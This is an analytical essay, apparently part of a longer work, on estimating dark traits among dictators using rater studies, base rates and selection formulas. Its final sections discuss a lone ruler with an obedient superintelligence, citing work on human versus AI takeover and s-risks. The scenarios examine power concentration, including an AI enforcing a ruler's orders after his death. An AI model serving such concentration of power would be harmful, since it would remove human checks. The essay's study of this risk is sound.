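Agreement between raters is often the only evidence available in a study of a dead ruler. Coolidge and colleagues accept that it does not prove their scores right, but they consider it a necessary step towards doing so. How strongly it supports the scores depends on why the raters agree.

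Suppose several historians rate many rulers for callousness, and each historian's scores vary for three independent reasons. Real differences between the rulers account for a share T of the variance. Errors that all the historians make because they read the same books account for a share S, and each historian's own errors for a share E. The correlation between two historians is then

agreement = (T + S) / (T + S + E)

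and the correlation between one historian's scores and the truth is

accuracy = √(T / (T + S + E))

Suppose that 30 per cent of the variance in historians' scores comes from real differences between rulers (T), 40 per cent from errors the historians share (S) and 30 per cent from each historian's own errors (E). Two historians' scores would then correlate at 0.70, but each historian's scores would correlate with the rulers' true traits at only 0.55. Averaging the scores of five historians divides E by five and leaves S unchanged. The reliability of the average rises to 70/76, or 0.92, but its correlation with the true traits rises only to √(30/76), or 0.63. Averaging the scores of a thousand historians would raise that correlation only to about 0.65.

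These percentages are invented, and nobody knows how large the shared errors are for real dictators, though they may sometimes be large. Langer and Murray both relied on Rauschning's mostly fictitious conversations with Hitler, so part of their agreement came from his fabrications.

Raters who share sources may also share correct information, and a reputation can be deserved. Research on ordinary people gives some reason to trust informants. Coolidge and colleagues cite a study of married couples in which people's own answers about their personality problems correlated at 0.51 with their spouses' answers and at 0.36 with their friends'. But those spouses and friends knew the person well, and the researchers could compare their answers with the person's own, which nobody can do for Hitler.

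Coolidge had earlier tried the method on his own grandmother, ten years after her death, with her three elder daughters as raters. The daughters' ratings correlated at 0.56. The five historians, who had never met Hitler, rated his personality disorders with a correlation of 0.55. Either historians can learn as much about a stranger as daughters know about their mother, or raters who rely on the same reputation can agree as closely as raters who knew the person all their lives.

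A correlation between two profiles also ignores their level, and the first and fourth of the historians show how much this can hide. Their scores for Hitler on the 14 personality disorders correlated at 0.65, which looks like fair agreement. But the first gave him an average of 71 and the fourth an average of 57. The first put him at or above the clinical threshold of 70 for nine disorders, and the fourth did so for two. (They both gave him 74 for sadism.)

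### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers who rated a man highly for physique also tended to rate him highly for intelligence, leadership and character. He thought the officers had formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every rating. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and it works with bad opinions as well as good ones. A historian who despises a ruler may give him high ratings for narcissism, deceit and cruelty without separate evidence of each.

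One dimension accounted for 52.6 per cent of the variation in the ratings in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*. It could reflect a halo effect, in which an expert's overall impression of a candidate influences the rating of each trait. If the eight traits had been unrelated, a single dimension would have accounted for about 12.5 per cent. If every pair of traits had been correlated with the same strength r, ignoring the sign, the share would have been (1 + 7r)/8, so 52.6 per cent corresponds to an r of about 0.46. An expert who thought a candidate callous would therefore often have thought him vain, manipulative and quarrelsome as well.

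Nai and Toros offer a different interpretation. Earlier research had found that agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability tend to go together, and they think the dark traits belong at the opposite end of the same broad dimension. But they come close to conceding a halo effect when they cite research suggesting that people judge public figures by simplified schemes, because an expert using such a scheme will miss real differences between a candidate's traits.

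The rest of their data is evidence against a pure halo effect. Extraversion and openness are also attractive qualities, so a general liking for a candidate should have raised his scores on both. Instead, these two traits formed a second dimension, which accounted for 18.4 per cent of the variation and was largely unrelated to the dark traits. The historians who rated Hitler also distinguished between traits to some extent, giving him near-normal average scores on the dependent, histrionic and self-defeating scales.

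Researchers could reduce the problem by asking one group of experts about a ruler's vanity and another about his cruelty. If the two sets of scores still correlated, individual raters' opinions of him could not be the cause, although his reputation could be. Nai and Toros had little chance of separating the dark traits anyway, because they asked only two questions about each.

### Seven experts on Donald Trump

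Studies of living politicians can test how well experts judge personality when they have plenty of evidence but do not yet know how the career will end. For *How Reliable Are Personality Judgments by Political Experts?*, Joly and Hofmans (2023) asked 11 Belgian journalists and academics who specialised in American politics to rate Donald Trump in April 2018, during his first term. Seven did so. One of the others declined because he or she was not a psychologist and did not feel competent to judge. The questionnaire had 60 items on five broad traits, none of them a dark trait, though low agreeableness comes close.

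Joly and Hofmans measured whether the experts gave the same answers, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By the usual standard, 0.80 is good and anything below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions. The experts' alpha was 0.56 for the whole questionnaire, 0.71 for agreeableness, and between 0.31 and 0.53 for the other four traits.

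These figures need careful interpretation because alpha also depends on how much the answers vary from item to item. The experts gave Trump mostly high marks across the items about how active he was, so their answers varied little from one item to the next. Joly and Hofmans report an alpha of 0.03 for these items and conclude that the experts differed tremendously. However, if s is the standard deviation of all the answers on a topic, the typical spread between experts on a single item is about s√(1 − α), which can be small even when alpha is near zero.

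| Topic of the items | Alpha | Typical spread between experts, in points on a five-point scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostility towards other people | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Activity | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Dependability | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Cheerful feelings | 0.04 | 1.05 |
| Unhappy feelings | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| Orderliness | 0.23 | 1.15 |

The experts agreed about as closely on Trump's activity as on his hostility. Their ratings of his feelings, which they could not observe, differed by more than a point, but their ratings of how orderly, unconventional and considerate he was differed slightly more. Joly and Hofmans had expected better agreement on traits that show in behaviour, and the corrected figure for activity fits that expectation better than the published one.

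The study concerns seven people's opinions of one very unusual politician. Joly and Hofmans do not reject expert ratings in general, and they stress that the average of several experts' ratings is more reliable than any single rating. Nai and Maier (2021), in *Can anyone be objective about Donald Trump?*, compared expert surveys from the United States, Germany and the Netherlands and found that the experts' politics affected their ratings less than some had feared.

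### Voters on Trump and Clinton

Ordinary voters did much worse. In *Voters’ Attributions of Psychopathic Traits to Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton*, Jose, Roseman and colleagues (2025) asked Americans who had voted in 2016 to rate how often each candidate showed each of 17 traits from the Psychopathy Checklist, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). They surveyed 313 people just after Trump's inauguration in 2017 and another 297 after his first impeachment trial in 2020.

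| Raters | Trump's average | Clinton's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton voters, 2017 | 4.24 | 2.08 |
| Trump voters, 2017 | 2.79 | 3.37 |
| Clinton voters, 2020 | 4.37 | 2.12 |
| Trump voters, 2020 | 2.97 | 3.43 |

Jose and colleagues found that Clinton voters and Trump voters each thought the other side's candidate was the more psychopathic. Party loyalty probably explains much of this pattern, although the study asked people how they had voted, not which party they belonged to. Clinton voters saw a wider gap between the candidates than Trump voters did. This could reflect a real difference between the candidates or stronger feelings among the people who had lost, and the study had no independent measure to show which. Wright and Tomlinson (2018), in *Personality profiles of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump*, also found strong links between the politics of 354 Americans and their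 ratings of the two candidates.

A researcher who surveyed only one of these groups would have found considerable agreement and no sign of bias. Studies of Hitler have a similar limitation, because nearly everyone qualified to rate him condemns him. For Mao or Stalin, researchers could recruit raters with opposite sympathies, and any trait both camps reported would be much better supported.

### Counting words instead of asking experts

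Speech analysis avoids some of these problems because a leader's reputation doesn't affect a computer's word count. Most of this work measures how complex a leader's thinking is, or his "operational code", meaning his beliefs about how hostile the political world is and which methods succeed in it. Neither is a dark trait, though a belief that force always works would be relevant to a ruler's cruelty.

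The results depend on which statements researchers choose. *Issues in assessing psychological characteristics at a distance* (Schafer, 2000) introduced a set of studies of American presidents that compared leaders with their advisers, public statements with private ones, and prepared texts with spontaneous remarks. *Assessing Psychological Characteristics at a Distance* (Walker, 2000) concluded from these studies that leaders' scores are less stable over short periods, on narrow topics and in private. Researchers could still use the scores to tell leaders apart, so the method does reflect something about the leader or his staff.

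A dictator's speeches are also performances. A program that interpreted Hitler's talk of peace in the 1930s literally would have scored him as more peaceable than he was. But researchers assessing Machiavellianism could compare what a ruler told the public with what he told his generals in the same week. Wide, repeated differences would be evidence of deceit, even if someone else had drafted the public version.

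Simple word counts can be a poor guide to personality even when no speechwriter is involved. Angela Carey and colleagues (2015) studied more than 4,800 people and found almost no relation between narcissism and the use of words such as "I" and "me", although many people assume that narcissists use them unusually often.

### A blinded test

A better study would give psychologists records from a ruler's early life without telling them whose they were. School reports, letters, army files and police reports would be suitable if they were written before he became famous. An editor would remove names, places and anything that revealed what became of him. The psychologists would also receive files on comparable men who never ruled, such as the ruler's classmates, fellow officers and defeated rivals. Molly Harrower used the same principle when she mixed the Nuremberg inkblot records with other people's.

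Researchers could measure the effect of hindsight by giving one group of psychologists files with the names removed and a second group the same files with the names left in. If the first group scored young Stalin at 60 for sadism and the second scored him at 76, knowing who he was would account for the 16-point difference. None of the studies that rated dictators on questionnaires made this comparison.

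A psychologist who reads a file about a failed Austrian painter or a Georgian seminarian turned bank robber will probably guess the name, so the researchers would have to ask for guesses and exclude the ratings of anyone who guessed correctly. They would also have to leave out much of the most vivid material. Iremashvili's memoir of Stalin's childhood, for example, appeared when Stalin already ruled the Soviet Union, and what Stalin became may have changed how Iremashvili remembered him.

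To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large difference between the groups (0.8 standard deviations), the study would need about 26 dictators and 26 comparison men. Early records good enough for this probably do not survive for that many dictators. Thin records would make the ratings less reliable, so the study would need even larger groups.

Even a successful test would show only whether future dictators were already unusual as young men, before they had power. It would miss any cruelty that developed in office.

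### Which traits are visible from outside

Machiavellianism is probably the easiest dark trait to judge from afar, at least where private papers survive. Historians can look for deceit by comparing what a ruler said with what the records show he knew or planned, without guessing at his emotions. Soviet documents made this comparison possible for Kim Il-sung's invasion of South Korea, even though historians know almost nothing about his private life.

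Narcissism is also fairly visible, because a man who craves admiration has to seek it from other people. Experts in Nai and Toros's survey rated leaders on eight traits, and their ratings were most consistent for narcissism. But it is hard to decide how much narcissism is abnormal in a politician. Dekleva remarks that calling leaders narcissistic is like calling bright people smart. A personality cult may also serve the regime as well as the ruler's vanity.

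Outsiders can judge a ruler's callousness reasonably well when he knew of suffering he could easily have relieved and did nothing. They need to establish what he knew and when, as historians have partly done for Mao's famine. Psychopathy as a whole is harder to judge because outsiders must also assess remorse, attachment and impulsiveness, and the best evidence about those comes from relatives and servants.

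Enjoyment of others' suffering is the hardest trait to judge because it is a feeling, and outsiders can only infer it from what a ruler says and does. Psychologists can ask volunteers whether they enjoyed hurting someone, or test whether they will do extra work for the chance. A dictator will not answer honestly, and the second test seldom applies to him because other people carry out his orders. The acts that might reveal pleasure usually have another possible motive, such as deterrence or revenge. Even if Hitler's adjutant had watched him study the photographs of the hanged conspirators for an hour, the adjutant would have had to guess whether Hitler felt pleasure, anger or relief.

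## How common the traits were among all dictators

Nobody has measured how common narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism or sadism was among twentieth-century dictators. That would require assessing every dictator of the period or a random sample of them, and the existing studies did neither. Coolidge and his colleagues chose Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il because they were notorious, and biographers write more about rulers who killed or conquered on a large scale.

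Hitler's and Saddam's profiles correlated at 0.79, and according to Scientific American, Coolidge and Segal then suggested that six personality disorders might be typical of dictators in general. Their next subject, Kim Jong-il, was also notorious, so his scores could not show whether the pattern held for less notorious dictators. UBC Magazine's *The “strongmen” who are breaking democracies* describes autocratic leaders as more likely to score highly on dark traits. But the article is largely about elected leaders, in countries such as Hungary and Turkey, and elections may favour different kinds of people than coups do.

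### Several hundred dictators

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz published the best-known dataset of modern dictatorships, which lists 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Many of these regimes had several leaders, so the number of dictators is higher.

Two other datasets together suggest a minimum of about 380 dictators since 1946. Svolik counts 303 who lost power by unconstitutional means, and Frantz and Kendall-Taylor count 79 who died in office of natural causes. Hardly anyone can be in both groups. A few of these dictators came to power only after 2000, but the total leaves out those who retired, handed over to a chosen successor or were still ruling when the data end. It also leaves out everyone who lost power before 1946, including Hitler and Mussolini. A reasonable guess for the whole century is between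 500 and 1,000 dictators.

Althaus and Baumann name ten twentieth-century dictators with clearly elevated dark traits and say there were many others. Those ten are at most 2 per cent of all the century's dictators.

### Ludwig's survey of rulers

The psychiatrist Arnold Ludwig carried out the broadest survey of the century's leaders for his book *King of the Mountain* (2002). He profiled every ruler of a recognised country, elected or not, for a total of 1,941 people in 199 countries. In a C-SPAN interview, also titled *King of the Mountain* (2002), he said that the work took 18 years and that he read more than 1,200 biographies. He studied 377 of the rulers more closely because he could find much more personal information about them.

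Ludwig sorted rulers into six classes: monarchs, tyrants, visionaries, authoritarians, transitional leaders and democrats. His tyrants, such as François Duvalier of Haiti and Saddam Hussein, rule mainly for power and its privileges. His visionaries, such as Stalin and Mao, set out to remake their countries according to their own ideas. His authoritarians, such as Juan Perón of Argentina, believe in law and order and do not hold office only for their own gain.

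*King of the Mountain* reports high rates of alcoholism, drug use, depression, mania and paranoia among certain kinds of rulers. The quotation page *Arnold M. Ludwig* quotes Ludwig as calling paranoia "naturally common among all kinds of rulers, especially tyrants" and visionaries. But none of these conditions is a dark trait. A depressed or alcoholic ruler is not necessarily callous, and a suspicious one may have real enemies, so even exact rates for each kind of ruler would not show how many dictators were psychopaths or sadists.

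Ludwig's classes are also a poor basis for comparing personalities, because he defined them partly by motive. If a ruler has to be selfish to count as a tyrant, then tyrants are selfish by definition. The 377 rulers he studied closely are about a fifth of the total, and they were probably more famous than the rest, since famous rulers leave more personal information.

His conclusion gives little support to the idea of a single dictatorial personality. He found a wide range of personality types among rulers, who had nothing in common except a fervent desire to rule, although those drawn to the same kind of rule shared certain features. The Publishers Weekly review of *King of the Mountain* called his research exhaustive but found many of his assumptions unsupported, such as the claim that every society wants a ruler because that is the natural order. That criticism applies more to his comparison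 of politicians with apes than to his description of the rulers.

### How common the traits are in the population

Whether dictators were unusual depends on how common each trait is among ordinary people. *What is malevolence?* puts psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder at about 2 per cent or more each. Published figures vary a good deal around that.

| Condition | How researchers measured it | Share of people |
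| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychopathy | Psychopathy Checklist | 1.2% |
| Psychopathy | All instruments combined | 4.5% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | American survey, original scoring | 6.2% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | Same survey, stricter scoring | 1.0% |
| Wish to make some people suffer | One statement, answered by online volunteers | Over 16% |

The psychopathy figures come from a 2021 meta-analysis by Ana Sanz-García and colleagues. The Psychopathy Checklist gives the lower rate partly because a trained assessor scores it, while many of the other instruments are self-report questionnaires.

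The two figures for narcissistic personality disorder come from the same interviews with about 35,000 Americans. Frederick Stinson and colleagues (2008) diagnosed people who had enough symptoms if at least one symptom caused distress or problems in their lives. Timothy Trull and colleagues (2010) counted only the symptoms that caused distress or problems, and the rate fell by more than four-fifths. Under the stricter rule, a contented and successful narcissist does not have the disorder, which would exclude many dictators.

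Under the original scoring, the rate was 7.7 per cent among men and 4.8 per cent among women. The rate among men is the better comparison for dictators, since *King of the Mountain* found no female dictators.

Sadism is harder to count because it has no general diagnosis. *What is malevolence?* reports that 16 per cent of more than 37,000 people who answered an online questionnaire about dark traits agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering with them. Someone who wants revenge on a former husband might agree with that, and a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't want to suffer himself might disagree. The statement seems closer to spite, which the essay treats as a separate trait from sadism. The essay judged about 3 per cent of respondents' whole sets of answers to be concerning in someone with influence over very powerful AI. People who choose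 to answer such a questionnaire may also differ from everyone else.

The rate of any trait also depends on the cut-off researchers choose. The table shows the rates at four cut-offs if scores follow a bell curve. The right-hand column is for a hypothetical group whose average score is one standard deviation above normal, with the usual spread.

| Cut-off (T score) | Ordinary people above it | Group averaging 60 |
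| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 16% | 50% |
| 65 | 7% | 31% |
| 70 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 75 | 0.6% | 7% |

People scoring above 60 are about three times as common in the group as in the general population, but people scoring above 75 are about eleven times as common. A moderate difference in averages can therefore produce a very large difference in the proportion of extreme cases, and a claim such as "dictators are seven times as likely to be narcissists" is hard to interpret unless the cut-off is known.

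### From the population to the palace

If violent struggles for power favour people with dark traits, those traits will be more common among dictators than in the general population. As an illustration, if 1 per cent of people had a trait that made them 30 times likelier to become dictators, there would be 30 dictators with the trait for every 99 without it, so about 23 per cent of dictators (30/129) would have it.

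If p is the share of the population with the trait and k is how many times likelier they are to become dictators, then

share of dictators with the trait = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

| Share of population with the trait | 5 times likelier | 30 times likelier | 100 times likelier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 23% | 50% |
| 2% | 9% | 38% | 67% |
| 4.5% | 19% | 59% | 82% |

If 1 per cent of people have the trait and they are 30 times likelier than others to become dictators, they will still be a minority of dictators. They would have to be 99 times likelier to make up half. But if 4.5 per cent of people have it, which is the combined figure for psychopathy, the same factor of 30 makes them a clear majority. The choice of questionnaire can therefore determine whether most dictators are estimated to be psychopaths.

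Nobody knows how common any of the traits was among dictators. Each was probably less common among hereditary rulers than among men who fought their way to power.

### Correcting for wrong ratings

If historians rated every dictator of the century and gave 60 per cent of them high scores for psychopathy, some of those ratings would be wrong, because historians share sources and know about the dictators' crimes. Estimating the true share would require knowing the method's sensitivity, which is the proportion of psychopaths it identifies, and its specificity, which is the proportion of other people it correctly identifies as not psychopaths.

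In this hypothetical case, historians give high scores to 90 per cent of real psychopaths and 40 per cent of everyone else. If 40 of every 100 dictators were psychopaths, 36 of them would get high scores, as would 24 of the other 60. A finding that 60 per cent of dictators had high scores would therefore mean that 40 per cent were psychopaths.

The general formula is

true share = (share rated high + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

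If the method gives low scores to 90 per cent of people who are not psychopaths, rather than 60 per cent, the estimated share of psychopaths is (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 62.5 per cent. If it gives low scores to only 40 per cent, the estimate is zero, because 100 people with no psychopaths among them would still produce 60 high scores.

To find the real sensitivity and specificity, researchers would need dictators whose traits they already knew from a better source, and they have none. They could partly test the method by having historians rate figures whom psychologists had examined in person, such as the Nuremberg defendants, and comparing the results. The formula also assumes that the method is equally error-prone for every ruler, but a rater is probably much more likely to give a false high score to a notorious killer than to a forgotten general.

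### The dictators nobody rated

Leaving dictators unrated can cause more uncertainty about how common a trait was than rating some of them wrongly. If researchers rated 10 of 160 dictators without error and found that 9 had the trait, the true share among all 160 could still range from about 6 per cent (9 out of 160), if none of the others had it, to about 99 per cent (159 out of 160), if all of them did. The 90 per cent found among the rated dictators narrows that range only if they resemble the unrated ones.

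Only Hitler, Saddam and Kim Jong-il have full clinical profiles, and all three scored above 70 for sadistic personality disorder. Even if those scores are correct and there were only 500 dictators, the share who were sadistic could be anywhere from 0.6 to 100 per cent.

A fairly small random sample would help much more than further studies of famous tyrants in estimating how common the traits were. If historians rated 50 dictators chosen at random and 20 scored high, the share of all dictators who would be rated high would probably lie between about 26 and 54 per cent. Rating errors would still affect that figure, but the sample would no longer be skewed towards famous dictators. The main practical difficulty is that many of the 50 would have no good biography.

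### An estimate for each trait

Without such a sample, the ranges below can only be informed guesses, based on the biographies, the studies of other politicians and officials, and the calculations above. A dictator counts as having a trait if he would have had a T score of at least 70 while in office.

| Trait | Plausible share of dictators | Confidence in the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machiavellianism | 50 to 90% | Moderate |
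| Narcissism | 30 to 70% | Low |
| Psychopathy | 10 to 40% | Low |
| Sadism | 2 to 30% | Very low |

Machiavellianism was probably the most common trait. A man who plans a coup has to deceive the people who could stop him, and once in power he has to manage allies who may be planning another. The biographical evidence of this trait is good for Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung. The exceptions would include some hereditary monarchs, and generals or party officials whom their colleagues chose because they seemed harmless. The range is wide because some rulers may have deceived people only when their position required it, which would not make them Machiavellian.

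Narcissism was probably common too, but fame distorts estimates of it more than for the other traits, because rulers who put up statues of themselves attract biographers and those who avoid publicity are easily forgotten. António Salazar, who ruled Portugal from 1932 to 1968, lived frugally and disliked addressing crowds. Vanity also isn't unique to dictators. The interviewer Brian Lamb's notes in his copy of Ludwig's book list it as one of the seven "pillars" of political greatness, along with qualities such as courage and dominance. About 31 per cent of dictators would reach a T score of 70 for narcissism if their average were 65, and about 69 per cent would if it were 75.

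The range for psychopathy comes from the selection formula. If 2.3 per cent of people reach the cut-off and they are 5 to 30 times as likely as other people to become dictators, they make up 11 to 41 per cent of dictators. Callousness alone was very likely more common than the full trait, as it was among Pinochet's officers.

The evidence on dictators' sadism is so poor that any estimate must rest almost entirely on the trait's correlation with psychopathy, which is 0.58. If dictators averaged 1.5 standard deviations above normal for psychopathy and nothing selected directly for sadism, they would average 0.58 × 1.5, or 0.87, standard deviations above normal for sadism, and about 13 per cent would score 70 or higher. The real figure could be higher if sadists are especially drawn to power. It could also be close to the population rate, since the biographies of Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Kim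 Il-sung contain no undisputed proof that any of them enjoyed other people's pain.

The four ranges can't be added together, because many dictators would have had more than one trait. Althaus and Baumann call a person malevolent if he shows clear signs of at least some highly elevated dark traits. By these estimates, at least half of all dictators would count as malevolent, but many of them only because they were manipulative.

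### What set the mass killers apart

If Machiavellianism was so common among dictators, it cannot explain why a few of them killed millions. Callousness is a somewhat better explanation, because a ruler probably needs to be callous to order mass killing. But far more dictators seem to have been callous than ordered it.

Ludwig's classification of rulers suggests a better explanation. Lamb's notes on Ludwig's book list Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Mussolini and Pol Pot among the visionaries, as the "infamous five". A ruler who mainly wants wealth and obedience can stop killing once people obey him, but one who wants to abolish a class or purify a race has no such reason to stop.

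The political theorist Waller Newell drew a similar distinction in *Tyrants* (2016). He separated rulers who treat the country as their own property from reforming tyrants and from "millenarian" ones, who kill in the hope of creating a perfect society. Devlin (2020) also considers personality in *The perversion of utopia*, describing a line of malignant narcissists from Jan of Leiden, who ruled the German city of Münster as a prophet in the 1530s, to Hitler. The line includes Hong Xiuquan, who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus and began a rebellion in nineteenth-century China in which at least 20 million people died. Grandiosity and utopian belief can go together, as these examples show, but Devlin chose leaders who had both, so the examples cannot show how often utopian rulers are narcissists.

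Not every dictator who wanted to transform society committed mass murder on this scale. Lamb's list of visionaries also includes Fidel Castro, Sukarno of Indonesia and Atatürk. On Ludwig's scale of political greatness, which gives points for conquest and social change whether or not they did any good, Atatürk scored 31, Mao 30 and Stalin 29. By this measure the three had a similar effect on their countries, although they killed very different numbers of people.

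Dictators can also commit mass killings without a utopian doctrine. Francisco Macías Nguema ruled Equatorial Guinea from 1968 to 1979 without a coherent programme for a new society, and his government killed tens of thousands of people in a country of about 300,000. He is less famous than Stalin partly because his country was so small. A country's population limits how many people its ruler can kill, so a list of the deadliest dictators favours those who ruled large countries.

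In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), the political scientist Barbara Harff tested explanations for mass killing by comparing 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Of these, 35 led to genocide or to the mass murder of political opponents. Mass killing was about two and a half times as likely where the ruling elite held an ideology that excluded some group of people from protection. It was also more likely under autocracies, after greater political upheaval, and in countries where such killing had happened before. Harff did not measure the leaders' personalities, so her results cannot show how much personality also mattered.

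War is another part of the explanation, since it gives rulers enemies and cover for their actions. Ludwig told C-SPAN that 74 per cent of dictators were involved in a war or rebellion while in office, compared with 37 per cent of democratic leaders. He also found that rulers who fought wars or killed their own citizens for a social programme stayed in power "far longer" than others. This does not prove that violence kept them there, because a longer rule also allows more time for a war to break out. If the chance of war were 4 per cent a year under any ruler, one who lasted 2 years would have an 8 per cent chance of seeing a war, and one who lasted 20 years would have a 56 per cent chance.

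## What the base rates imply for a single ruler with a superintelligence

Officials and army commanders did not carry out most of Hitler's demolition order of March 1945. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, might have carried it out without their help.

Nobody has built a superintelligence or knows how to guarantee that one would obey a single person. But imagining a ruler who had one is useful because it removes most of the circumstances that might explain a dictator's cruelty, leaving mainly his character to explain it.

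### What obedient machines would change

Every twentieth-century dictator needed soldiers, police and clerks, so he had to keep some powerful people satisfied. If machines did that work, a ruler's allies could not threaten to withhold it. He would not have to purge them to protect himself, but they could not restrain him. With an obedient superintelligence, Kim Il-sung could have ignored the Soviet and Chinese envoys who made him reinstate his critics in 1956.

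The ruler would also be better informed. A superintelligence could probably tell him which of his generals were plotting and give him the kind of accurate harvest figures that Mao's officials were afraid to report.

Stalin's successors announced an amnesty within weeks of his death. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who has an obedient AI and can avoid death by copying his mind onto a computer. Even a ruler who did die could leave the AI orders to keep enforcing his wishes.

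A single ruler with a superintelligence would not need his subjects' labour or taxes, so he would have little reason to exploit them, but also no practical reason to keep them alive.

All of this assumes that the ruler has no rival with a comparable system. While several people or governments are still competing for control, each has as much to fear as any past dictator.

### Cruelty that might stop and cruelty that might grow

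Machiavellianism was probably the most common dark trait among dictators, and most of the cruelty that goes with it is a means to an end. Stalin kept changing allies in the 1920s to defeat his rivals, but a ruler without rivals would have no need to do this. The danger comes earlier, while a manipulative man still needs help and can get it by promising to share power. Once he rules alone, nobody can make him keep the promise.

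Psychopathy is harder to classify because a callous ruler does not necessarily want people to suffer, but gives their suffering little or no weight. Once he is rich and safe, he has fewer reasons to hurt them, so the harm should fall. It might still be very large if people were in the way of something he wanted, such as the land they lived on. If he were also impulsive, a superintelligence could carry out an order before he had time to regret it.

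Security would not satisfy a narcissist's craving for admiration. Mao relaunched the Great Leap Forward over a letter from Peng Dehuai that did not endanger his life. A commenter on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, points out that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, and expects a dictator to shape culture so that people keep a high opinion of him. Seth Herd, one of the two debaters, replies that the easiest way to win good opinions would be to give people what they want. A narcissist at least has a reason to keep other people alive, because he wants their admiration.

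A sadist's cruelty is an end in itself, so a sadistic ruler whose power was secure would still want to hurt people and would no longer be restrained. Russian serfdom shows what this can look like on a small scale. In 1768 a court convicted the landowner Darya Saltykova of killing 38 of her serfs, whose deaths brought her no profit. She had been able to ignore complaints for years, until two serfs got a petition to Catherine the Great, but the victims of a ruler with a superintelligence would have no higher authority to petition.

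A ruler can also want revenge for its own sake, as Mao may have when he neglected the dying Liu Shaoqi. A secure ruler might therefore want to punish his old enemies even though he would have no need to.

A ruler may also remain afraid after the danger has passed. One as suspicious as Stalin might think the superintelligence was lying when it told him that nobody was plotting against him.

History offers only weak evidence on how much of a ruler's cruelty would stop if a superintelligence made him secure. The steep fall in Soviet executions in 1939 suggests that Stalin could largely stop killing when he saw no further use for it. The tyrants Glad studied became crueller as their power grew, but each could still have been killed or overthrown, so none was as secure as a ruler with a superintelligence might be.

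### The pessimistic case

Althaus and Baumann's worst case is permanent rule by a malevolent dictator, which would prevent any better future and leave nobody to check his sadism. They classify it partly as an "s-risk", a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. They also describe harm he could do before his rule became permanent, such as ignoring signs that an AI system was unsafe or making threats that turned a dispute into a catastrophic war. They acknowledge that such specific scenarios are speculative.

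*What is malevolence?* argues that the risk would be considerable even if the people who controlled very powerful AI were no worse than average, and that they would probably be substantially worse. Sincere moral beliefs would not be much protection. Hitler, for example, was a vegetarian for moral reasons, and at dinner he described the slaughter of animals to put his colleagues off meat.

In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) thinks the people who would seize control of the world would tend to be self-obsessed and high in Dark Triad traits. Because people vary enormously in how moral they are, strong selection could produce a ruler far worse than average. Davidson accepts that such people often behave badly for practical reasons, which would weaken once they had security and abundance. He worries more about sadism and revenge.

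Readers of an earlier version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, disagreed about what Hitler would have done with unlimited power. One thought that he had protected his inner circle because he needed their cooperation, and that he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced people with AIs he preferred. Another answered that most human desires beyond physical needs concern other people, so a ruler would want real humans around him. That argument gives some reason to expect that people would survive, but less reassurance about how they would live, since a ruler may want people to fear him.

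In the LessWrong debate, Herd's opponent cousin_it cites Leopold II, the Belgian king who personally owned the Congo from 1885 to 1908. Leopold treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. His character alone cannot explain the difference, which cousin_it attributes to how much power he had over each people. Leopold was also making money from Congolese rubber, which a ruler with a superintelligence would not need. Cousin_it replies that the early United States did not need the Native Americans either. But American settlers did want their land, so neither example shows how a ruler behaves when he has nothing to gain from mistreating people.

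Cousin_it's other argument applies even if the ruler is not greedy. A ruler rich enough to spare resources for "his favourite creatures" might not choose existing humans. He could create new beings he liked more, or keep some people and discard the rest.

### The case for cheap generosity

Herd makes the opposing case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He argues that most of the suffering rulers have inflicted came from greed, fear or ignorance. For example, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he severely reduced production in later years. An honest superintelligence would have exposed the plan, and abundance would have made it unnecessary.

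Abundance also makes generosity cheap. Suppose a ruler gives a share s of all resources to everyone else and keeps the rest. If he gives other people's welfare a weight w and his own a weight 1 − w, and extra resources matter less and less to both, he might try to maximise

(1 − w) ln(1 − s) + w ln s

The best choice is s = w, so if he gave everyone else together only a thousandth of the weight, he would give them a thousandth of the resources. They would starve on that share of today's economy, but the same share of an economy a million times larger would be a thousand times what the world now produces.

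A commenter on *Alignment to evil* replies to this argument that a tiny interest in other people's suffering could also produce an enormous amount of it. The commenter adds that people can feel strong empathy for those inside their moral circle and sadism towards those outside it. If so, a ruler who was kind on balance could still be merciless to his enemies.

*Alignment to evil* also mentions a survey in which about a tenth of people said they would create a hell with eternal suffering. Another commenter suspects that many were joking, because the figure was the same in the United States, Britain and Pakistan. The survey is poor evidence of how many people would actually do it.

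Herd thinks that security would improve the ruler's character as well as his behaviour. Past monarchs risked torture and death for themselves and their families if they lost power. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would not face that risk. He could spend centuries listening to critics who could not hurt him and to an adviser with no reason to flatter him. Herd concludes that secure power "probably purifies" people who begin with slightly more goodwill than malice. He puts the probability of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent and that of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10 per cent.

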